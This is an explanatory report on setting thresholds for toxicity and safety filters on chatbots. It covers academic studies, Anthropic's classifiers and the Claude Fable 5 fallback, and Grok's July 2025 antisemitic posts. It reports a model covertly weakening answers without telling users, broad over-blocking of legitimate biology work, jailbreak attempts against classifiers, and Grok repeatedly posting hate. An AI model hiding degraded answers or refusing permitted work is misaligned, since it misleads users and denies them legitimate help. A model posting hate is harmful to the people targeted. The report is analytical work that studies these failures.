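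With the penalties from Lammerts and colleagues' survey, the band would run from 17% to 71%. The researchers applied their survey values to three hate speech classifiers, using a single confidence cut-off to decide which tweets to send to people. When they counted only the penalties, the best cut-off sent 20–32% of tweets to people if the tweets came from the dataset used for training, and at least 98% if they came from a similar but separate dataset. When they also gave credit for correct decisions, the best policy in all but one case was to send no tweets to people.

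Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, based the cost of a review on reviewers' pay and the cost of an error on the business a company would lose when customers left. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. They trained a second model to predict which of a language model's moderation verdicts were wrong, and sent the doubtful ones to human reviewers. They report that 148 reviews reduced the cost from $127 to $38 on a test set where GPT-4o mini gave 150 wrong verdicts.

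The true saving must be smaller. At that price, 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors, so even if every review caught an error, the total would fall only to about $82. Bachar and colleagues' formula adds the cost of every error that gets through and subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it counts each catch twice. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines like this, and found a similar mistake in the cost table of a bank loan dataset.

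Human review also helps less when a model is confident about its errors. In *Safety-Flag*, sending the least confident half of the verdicts to people reduced the error rate among those left to the model from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B.

Reviewers' time is limited too. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models moderation as a queue in which posts wait until a reviewer is free. If 2% of a million outputs fell within the review band, reviewers would have to check 20,000 texts. Each additional text makes the others wait longer, so c_R rises as the band widens. A chatbot's user may not wait for a review at all.

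### Choosing a threshold without naming the costs

Operators who cannot judge how much worse one type of error is than the other can use a statistical rule to set the threshold. But Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that any threshold is optimal for some cost ratio, even if the person choosing it had none in mind.

The Neyman–Pearson approach limits one type of error and minimises the other. For a toxicity filter, this can mean maximising recall while keeping the false positive rate at or below α. The value of α expresses how much of the limited error the user will tolerate (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*).

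Choosing α requires a value judgement. In the example, a 5% cap allows threshold A and a 0.5% cap allows only B, so choosing between the caps means deciding whether preventing one miss justifies 60 wrongful blocks. A cap also treats false positives below it as harmless and those above it as unacceptable, however many misses they would prevent. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, set a 1% cap for a detector of attacks on language models because, they say, users start to ignore or bypass a detector that raises more false alarms than this. They call the cap "a deployment choice". In the million-output example, a 1% cap would allow 9,950 wrongful blocks.

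A threshold chosen to cap the false positive rate in a sample may exceed that cap on new data, even if the new data come from the same distribution. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and, in each, chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Methods with a statistical guarantee leave a margin for this sampling error.

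Other rules limit a different quantity. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests maximising recall while keeping precision at least as high as human moderators achieve. This treats the moderators' current rate of wrongful removals as acceptable. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls a miss "a critical failure" and a false positive "a utility loss", and limits the share of passed items that are harmful. When toxicity is rare, such a limit can be too easy to meet. In the example, the share is 0.03% at threshold A, 0.1% at B and 0.5% with no filter, so a limit of 1% would be met without filtering.

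Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. F1 is twice the number of toxic texts caught, divided by the sum of the number of toxic texts and the number of flagged texts. Flagging one more text, which has probability p of being toxic, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1.

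The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. It can therefore never be above 0.5, so maximising F1 never gives a false positive more weight than a miss. Their relative weight depends on how good the classifier is. If the best F1 is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45 and a miss counts as 1.2 false positives. If the best F1 is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05 and a miss counts as 19 false positives. If a classifier gives every text the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. Whether a text is flagged can also depend on the rest of the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if that is the highest probability in its batch, but not if all the others have 0.5.

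F1 may also be of little help in choosing a threshold. Goehausen and Sousa split their data into five parts and chose a threshold by F1 for each. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. The paper concludes that the usual 0.5 is often suboptimal, but this holds only for operators who weigh false positives against false negatives as F1 does.

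One way to choose a threshold is to maximise **Youden's J**, a measure from medical testing that equals recall minus the false positive rate. J gives the two rates equal weight, so the weight of each error depends on how many toxic and acceptable texts there are. In the example, catching one more toxic text raises recall by 1/5,000, while wrongly flagging one more acceptable text raises the false positive rate by 1/995,000. A miss therefore counts as much as 199 wrongful blocks. J is higher at threshold A (0.90) than at B (0.795), whereas F1 is higher at B.

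Smits shows that maximising J weights misses and false alarms equally only when the base rate is 50%. If a better chatbot produced half as many toxic texts, maximising J would weight each miss about twice as heavily, although the harm to a reader would be the same. An operator who keeps the default threshold of 0.5 on a classifier calibrated on an even split of toxic and non-toxic texts is in effect maximising J, because the chance that a text with that score is toxic equals the base rate in the text being filtered.

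### When one cost per error is too simple

Some toxic texts do more harm than others. Elkan allows the cost of an error to differ from case to case, as when a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. Suppose wrongly blocking a text costs 1, letting through a mild insult costs 2, and letting through a credible threat costs 200. The filter should then block a possible mild insult when its probability of being toxic is at least 33%, and a possible credible threat when that probability is at least 0.5%. The operator therefore needs an estimate of each text's severity as well as its probability of being toxic.

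An average cost can mislead. Suppose missing a toxic text costs 5 in 95% of cases and 1,200 in the other 5%. The average is about 65, which is just enough to justify threshold A. But if the 750 additional texts that A catches are all mild, catching each one avoids a cost of only 5, and B has a much lower total cost. The choice depends on the harm done by the texts that score between the two thresholds, which an operator can estimate by having people read a sample of them. The audience matters too, since the same insult may do more harm to a child than to a researcher who asked for examples.

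Errors also harm some people more than others. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites evidence that moderation systems are more likely to wrongly remove comments by trans and Black users. Systems that rely on toxicity scores also have difficulty distinguishing a racist remark from someone's account of having received one. A threshold can therefore lower the total cost while increasing the harm to the people the filter should protect. The result also depends on whose harm is counted. Bachar and colleagues count lost customers, which leaves out harm to anyone who is not a customer. Lammerts and colleagues take the users' point of view, and acknowledge that this does not fully capture the harm to moderators who have to read hateful posts.

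Operators often don't need precise costs, however. Smits argues that it can be enough to know which error is more important to avoid. In the million-output example, an operator choosing between A and B only has to judge whether a miss is worse than 60 wrongful blocks. An operator whose estimates range from 5 to 30 wrongful blocks per miss can choose B without settling on a number. If the estimates range from 20 to 200, the operator needs to study the costs more closely, starting with the texts on which the two thresholds disagree.

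## What does a filter that is too strict cost?

The cost rule weights every false positive equally, but a strict filter's false positives cluster around certain words, topics and dialects, so some users run into them far more often than others. Welbl and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the same problem can arise in any filter trained on labelled comments.

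### A threshold of 0.01

Welbl and colleagues' output filter, which had a threshold of 0.01 and allowed up to four attempts, used scores from a classifier they had trained on public comments. The classifier was 96.8% accurate on comments held back for testing.

The researchers also filtered the model's training data by removing every web document that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, removed 78% of the documents, although only 0.6% of all documents scored 0.5 or more, the usual cut-off for toxicity. The filter therefore removed about 130 documents for each one that met the usual cut-off.

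The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 44% | 87% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter at 0.01 | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

Human raters judged 300 continuations per method, and their average toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores. The output filter alone did little damage to the writing, as average ratings for comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt each changed by at most one percentage point.

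### The texts that still scored high

After Welbl and colleagues applied their strongest measures, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false positives. The share of false positives grew as they made the filtering stricter or combined methods. Their published examples include a description of a beer, a paragraph about salmon and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which all scored 0.90 or 0.95. Five of the seven examples contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, so Perspective may have given them high scores because of those letters.

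Words for identity groups were another common trigger. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations and in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7% between the same two high-scoring groups.

One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so these percentages do not show that all such texts were harmless. Even so, filtering had removed much of the obvious abuse, and a larger share of the texts still above the threshold mentioned a group of people.

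An operator who saw these high scores might lower the threshold again. The filter would then remove mostly acceptable text, and Welbl and colleagues doubt that human readers would still find lower-scoring text less toxic. Perspective's scores also matched human ratings less closely with each added filter. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.35 with the output filter, and 0.17 when the researchers also filtered the training data at 0.05. Adding a third method, which steers the model while it writes, brought the correlation back to 0.49.

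### What a model loses when its training data is filtered

Filtering a model's training data is harder to undo than filtering its output, because it changes the model itself. An operator can raise an output filter's threshold the next day to let the blocked texts through, but has to retrain the model to include documents that were removed from its training data.

Welbl and colleagues measured this harm with the loss per token, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of a real text. A lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. Training on the most heavily filtered data raised the loss by 0.17 on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, and by 0.9 on documents that it scored at 0.5 or more. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test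 of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A toxicity classifier built on its internal representations also did slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.73, down from 0.78.

The loss rose most for text about and by marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about the women. Filtering can therefore create a disadvantage that the unfiltered model didn't have. Of the ethnic groups compared, the model was best at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans before filtering, but filtering raised the loss on those sentences the most.

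For African-American English, it widened an existing gap. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in this dialect, compared with 4.77 on tweets in what researchers call White-Aligned English. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a score above 0.5, but only 15.4% of the others, which helps explain why a filter based on its scores removes more of the dialect. (Whether different groups should have different thresholds is a separate question.)

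The classifier's scores also exaggerated how much the toxicity of the model's text differed between the dialects. With the tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability was 72% for African-American English and 59% for White-Aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They read only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a modest difference.

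### Minority dialects and changes of topic

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2 and different methods. They used pairs of tweets that expressed the same content in African-American and White-Aligned English, so subject alone could not explain a difference in results. They also collected non-toxic tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

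The main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss per token. One method uses a classifier to steer the model away from toxic text during generation. This method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities, which correspond to increases in loss of about 0.74 and 1.46 per token.

Stronger filtering widened the gap between the dialects. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of another method, which uses a second, smaller model to adjust each word's probability. Without this method, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

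They also tested an output filter, which sampled ten continuations and returned the least toxic one. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the filter and the other methods with those from the unmodified model, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The filter's continuations were less toxic but also less fluent. After prompts in African-American English, every method, including the filter, was more likely than the unmodified model to change the subject.

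This seems to conflict with Welbl and colleagues' finding that an output filter barely affects quality, but the two filters worked differently. Welbl and colleagues' filter took the first continuation that passed, while Xu and colleagues' always chose the lowest-scoring of ten, which gives the classifier more influence over the text. Xu and colleagues also had raters choose the better of two texts, which brings out small differences that separate ratings may not.

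Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Raters who do not know African-American English mistake some of it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or the name itself as a sign of toxicity. Part of the loss of quality occurred because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets.

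A filter that is too strict can force users to give up their own way of writing to get a chatbot to work properly. It can also prevent the chatbot from discussing a subject. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### How average loss can hide a missing topic

Loss and perplexity can reveal damage to a model, but they are poor measures of what an output filter blocks. Xu and colleagues left their output filter out of the perplexity results because it acts after the model has written the text and does not change the model's predictions. Welbl and colleagues calculated the loss of the model and filter together, and proved that this loss can rise only slightly, however biased the filter is.

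Consider a filter that draws texts until it accepts one. It always accepts a text on the right side of the threshold. It accepts any other text with a small probability ε, the minimum acceptance rate, so that it cannot go on drawing forever. Write p(x) for the probability that the model alone produces text x, c(x) for the probability that the filter accepts it, and Z for the average acceptance probability over everything the model writes. The system then produces x with probability

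p(x) × c(x) / Z.

Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, this is at least ε × p(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

added loss per token ≤ −(1/n) ln ε.

Suppose a classifier flags every text that mentions a female actor, and ε is one in 100 million. Readers will practically never see such a text, yet the loss on a 500-token article rises by at most 18.4/500, or about 0.037 per token. Filtering the training data added more than four times as much loss per token, even on the documents least likely to be toxic. The rejection is counted once per document and averaged over all its tokens, so the longer the text, the less its suppression raises the per-token loss.

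A small rise in loss can mean that a filter flags many sentences. Welbl and colleagues calculated that a filter of this kind with a threshold of 0.05 raised the loss by at most 0.02 on sentences about male actors and 0.03 on sentences about female actors. In this calculation, a sentence that passes adds nothing and one that fails adds 18.4 in total. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, the filter would have flagged about 3% of those about men and 4% of those about women. At a threshold of 0.01, the loss rose by 0.27 and 0.30, so the filter would have flagged around 37% and 41%. The sentences came from Wikipedia, so few of them can have been toxic.

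A large rise in loss for one group is therefore evidence of bias, but a biased filter can also cause only a small rise. The same is true of filtered training data, because a model that perfectly imitated a biased filter's output would have the same small rise in loss and the same missing topics. Counting how many acceptable texts the filter blocks on each topic avoids this problem, and benchmarks of needless refusal do the same for requests.

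### Refusal rates in production

Recent evidence from real traffic comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its classifiers target dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, rather than toxicity, and they judge users' requests as well as the model's outputs. Their error rates therefore can't be used as estimates for a toxicity filter, but they show how strict filtering affects a service with millions of ordinary users.

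Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The researchers put robustness first in an early prototype and found its refusal rates impractically high. For the next version they wrote more rules about what is harmless, which they found essential for limiting needless refusals. They also chose new thresholds to catch as many attempts to get around the safeguards as possible while keeping false positives under set limits. On everyday conversations of several turns, for example, the false positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point.

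On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system blocked over 95% of attempted attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. False positives increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, the field the classifiers were guarding. The rules also affected the false positive rate. Classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained by the same method on a different constitution had a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

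A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The oldest classified requests and answers separately. A newer one, the exchange classifier, evaluated each answer together with the request. A two-stage system screened everything with a classifier that used little compute, then checked what it flagged with one that used more. The final production system replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the chatbot's internal activity.

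| System | Share of production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Every newer system refused less and had fewer known weaknesses than the oldest one, so the researchers had improved the classifiers, not just moved a threshold. The order of the last two is less certain, because testers found five serious weaknesses in the two-stage system and only one in the production system. The 0.050% figure comes from a month, starting in December 2025, when the production system scored real traffic in the background.

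Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier study's 0.38%, but the classifiers guarded different subjects and used thresholds chosen in different ways. The fairer comparison is with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. All three rates include both correct refusals and false positives.

The two-stage design also shows how a filter can be strict without annoying many people. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, roughly 110 times the share the system finally refused. A false positive by the probe uses some extra computation, but the user never notices it, so the probe's threshold can be very low.

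### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went much further when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback. For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back.

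Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Programmers and accountants may have had hardly any interruptions, but biologists largely could not use the new model. The average hid the fact that a whole subject had become largely unavailable, just as average loss per token can.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another outside testing firm, reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

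The filter also made the model harder to evaluate. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another edition of the article, explains that Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a log but did not mention it in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

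### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fullest explanation of why it blocks requests it expects to be harmless. It sorts requests into harmful, ambiguous (useful for either attack or defence) and benign. The classifiers are meant to block the first two kinds, but Anthropic also sets them to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this group the safety margin. In toxicity-filter terms, the margin is a deliberately low threshold. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

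The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that look milder than they are. It is also meant to limit the harm from small failures, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier will usually get only probably benign requests through, not dangerous ones.

Anthropic's argument for accepting the false positives follows the cost rule. It thinks a miss in biology could be catastrophic, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone building a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is a probability of about one in a million, and nearly every flag will be wrong. The fallback makes each false positive less harmful, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also compares the broad filter with holding back the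 whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers. By that comparison, biologists lost little from the early release, because they would not have had Fable 5 in either case, and everyone else gained.

The argument is a weaker guide to how large the margin should be. Anthropic has not published a cost ratio or a probability at which its classifiers act, and a bad enough outcome can justify almost any threshold. The argument also depends on what the model can do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic does not apply the same fallback to biology questions on Claude Opus 5, which it considers less dangerous in that field. The case for a wide margin is much weaker for a toxicity filter, because a missed insult does limited harm and the filter may block text about the people it should protect.

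### What users and critics objected to

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's over-blocking became a running joke. Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

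His remark appears in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), which is mostly about a different safeguard. When Fable 5 detected requests about developing advanced AI models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and one former employee complained that the limits would get in the way of using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the restriction visible.

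The episode shows that the harm from a false positive depends on whether the user knows about it. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or use another model, while one who gets a weakened answer without being told may rely on it.

Visible fallbacks also have drawbacks, some of which Anthropic describes in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the older model unless the user switches back, in which case the original request may trigger the classifier again. If the classifiers for biology, copying or AI development block a request before any answer appears, the user still pays for it. Anthropic says it charges for these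 blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that these are the categories with its lowest false positive rates.

A biology classifier can have a low false positive rate and still block many legitimate biologists. Anthropic's policy covers "dual-use" work, which can serve both good and harmful ends, and a large fraction of requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still fall back. A classifier that stops a vaccine researcher is therefore often applying the policy correctly. The block doesn't count as a false positive, but the researcher loses just as much as if it were. Anthropic plans to let vetted researchers through by other routes.

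These interventions also hurt Anthropic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### The change in August

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. On September 1, Axios gave the same figure for medical and biology questions and reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

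If all the fallbacks that disappeared were false positives, and the traffic was otherwise the same, at least 85% of the launch version's biology flags were wrong. This is consistent with the company having chosen to block almost all of biology.

Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change. It says only that it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure does not measure missed requests. Suppose the launch version had sent 10,000 biology requests to the older model, 20 of them dangerous, and the new version sends 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10. The retraining may well have produced a better classifier, as Anthropic believes, but a more lenient threshold could have reduced fallbacks by the same amount.

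Anthropic reported that its update to the cybersecurity classifier at the end of June blocked one known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the update would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

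## What does a filter that is too lenient let through?

In the invented example, threshold B lets through 1,000 toxic texts in a million outputs. Any single answer therefore has a 0.1% chance of being toxic, but a user who receives 500 answers has about a 39% chance of getting at least one toxic text.

### How rare misses add up

Write q for the share of all outputs that are toxic and pass the filter. If outputs are independent, the chance that none of n outputs is a miss is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one is

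1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 0.1% of outputs are toxic texts that the filter misses, the chance that at least one gets through reaches 50% after 693 outputs. Threshold A misses only 250 toxic texts per million outputs, which lowers the chance over 500 outputs from 39% to 12%.

The chance climbs much faster for a model with no filter. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 Small, a very weak model from 2019, continue text from the web. Perspective scored 4.2% of the continuations above 0.5. At that rate, 25 independent continuations would include at least one above 0.5 about 66% of the time.

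Real outputs are not independent, because a hostile user or a sensitive topic can produce several misses in a row. Suppose q is 1% for one user in ten and zero for everyone else. The average q is still 0.1%, so users still get an average of 0.5 toxic texts per 500 answers, but only about 10% of users get any, and those users get about five each. If all 500 answers always passed or failed together, the chance of a miss would be only 0.1%, but a failure would mean 500 toxic texts. With any kind of dependence, the chance of at least one miss is at most n × q, which is 50% here.

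### Classifiers trained on comments, tested on chatbot users

Some toxic texts score just below the threshold, and lowering it slightly would catch them. Others score so low that catching them would also mean flagging a great deal of acceptable text. Both kinds appear in *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a demo of the open-source chatbot Vicuna. About 7.1% of the prompts were toxic.

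Lin and colleagues tested existing classifiers at their recommended settings. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on different datasets and compared the results.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% |
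| RoBERTa trained on *RealToxicityPrompts* | 36.9% | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective missed more than 97% of the toxic prompts, partly because its threshold was high. To save work, Lin and colleagues had people label only the prompts that Perspective scored above about 0.037, plus some extra test data. In a trial, that threshold missed one of 48 toxic prompts. But 39% of the prompts in the first batch scored above it, so a filter using it would flag about a third of acceptable prompts, and fewer than one in five of the prompts it flagged would be toxic.

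Better training data reduced false flags, which a lower threshold could not do. The classifiers trained on *RealToxicityPrompts* and on ToxicChat had nearly the same recall, but for every 100 toxic prompts caught, the first wrongly flagged about 171 prompts and the second only 32.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how people write. Social media users usually state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A polite request for a joke that belittles an ethnic group may contain no insult, so a classifier trained to recognise insults may miss it.

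The labels in ToxicChat describe users' prompts, so these recall figures don't apply to a filter on the chatbot's answers. But a toxic answer can also be politely worded. The joke itself, for example, might use only ordinary words.

### Hate without slurs

Implicit hate expresses contempt for a group without slurs, swearwords or threats. An example is the claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. A reader needs to know the stereotype behind this claim to recognise it as hateful. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues, reports that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate.

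Guard models still let some harmful text through. Surana and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama Guard and ShieldGemma often classified hateful metaphors as harmless. Versions of both models also missed many of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag*.

Other misses depend on the conversation. A user might ask whether people of a certain religion are less intelligent than others, and the chatbot might answer, "Yes, that's correct." Perspective scores each text without its context, so this answer gets the same score as it would after a question about the boiling point of water, and no threshold can block it in one case and allow it in the other.

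A classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together can at least tell the two cases apart. Lin and colleagues found that giving RoBERTa the chatbot's answer along with the prompt raised its F1 only slightly, from 72.1% to 72.6%. But RoBERTa was judging the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much seeing the prompt helps in judging an answer.

### When the classifier measures something else

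Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility in *Incivility or Invalidity?*. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. At that F1, if a filter caught half of the uncivil tweets, only about a quarter of the tweets it flagged would be uncivil. If a fifth of all the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give the same F1.

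F1 also tends to be low when positive cases are rare, so 0.33 alone does not show how well Perspective ranked the tweets. An earlier study, *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), gives more direct evidence of a mismatch between Perspective's scores and human judgments. People saw significant differences in civility between three American news programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them. The scores were especially noisy for speech that people judged civil or borderline.

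A classifier can still help answer some questions about incivility. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used Perspective to check its results on politicians' tweets. The scores reproduced the findings on populist parties and on parties in government, but not the change over time.

Guard models also measure something different from toxicity. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had 62 language models continue text from the web and scored the English results with both Perspective and the first Llama Guard. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.78, but some texts got nearly opposite scores.

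| Text | Llama Guard | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Link to more videos, after a pornographic prompt | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Advice on buying cannabis seeds | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Diary entry about a bad day, full of swearwords | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Joke about Christmas, full of swearwords | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Perspective detects rudeness, while Llama Guard detects breaches of a safety policy. That policy covers violence, hate, sexual content, drugs, weapons, crime and self-harm. The advice about cannabis seeds is polite, and the diary entry breaks none of these rules, so both classifiers may be right about both texts. The link is less clear, because Llama Guard is designed to classify an answer together with its prompt, and the explicit content was in the prompt.

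The high overall correlation between Perspective and Llama Guard is also weak evidence that they agree about hate. Llama Guard labelled 8,279 English prompts unsafe, 7,823 of them for sexual content and only 351 for violence and hate. Jain and colleagues conclude that Perspective is better at detecting explicit toxicity and hate speech, and Llama Guard at detecting subtler unsafe text.

An operator who wants to block pornography or drug advertising therefore needs a classifier trained for that purpose. Perspective would catch the link only with a threshold below 0.02, which is stricter than the one that removed most of Welbl and colleagues' training data. Blocking whatever either classifier flags would cover more kinds of harm, but it would also block the diary entry and the joke.

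### Who bears the harm

When a filter misses a toxic text in a private conversation, the user who asked for it may be the only reader. The people the text insults are harmed if the user shares it or treats them worse because of it. When a chatbot posts in public, those people can read the insult themselves.

Hartmann and colleagues list harms that online abuse does to its targets, including worse mental health, violence, and the silencing of marginalised people. The research they cite covers abuse in general, and text from a chatbot may have weaker or stronger effects. They also report that Perspective detects too little of the hate directed at marginalised groups and flags too much of what members of those groups write. A stricter threshold would protect these groups from more abuse but also block more of their own speech.

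Operators are also less likely to hear about misses than about false positives, because a user whose harmless request fails has a reason to complain, while a user who wanted an insult and got one does not. The classifier's scores can't reveal the misses either, since every text that passed scored below the threshold. To find them, someone has to read a sample of the texts that passed.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

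Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic conspiracy theories and praise for Hitler. Members of Congress wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

These misses were not independent. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted that it had misidentified a person it was attacking, then went back to making antisemitic comments about the same person, sometimes in the same conversation.

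xAI blamed a system update that was active for 16 hours. By its account, which Gold reported for CNN, the update made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact.

Some doubted that the update was a sufficient explanation. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a colleague's argument that a change of instructions would not make other companies' models behave this way. He also pointed out that the instructions xAI blamed were missing from its published set. One of the missing instructions described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

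Much less is known about the filter. On July 8 xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That could mean a new output filter, a lower threshold on an existing one, or new instructions to the model. PolitiFact asked the company what steps it was taking and got no reply.

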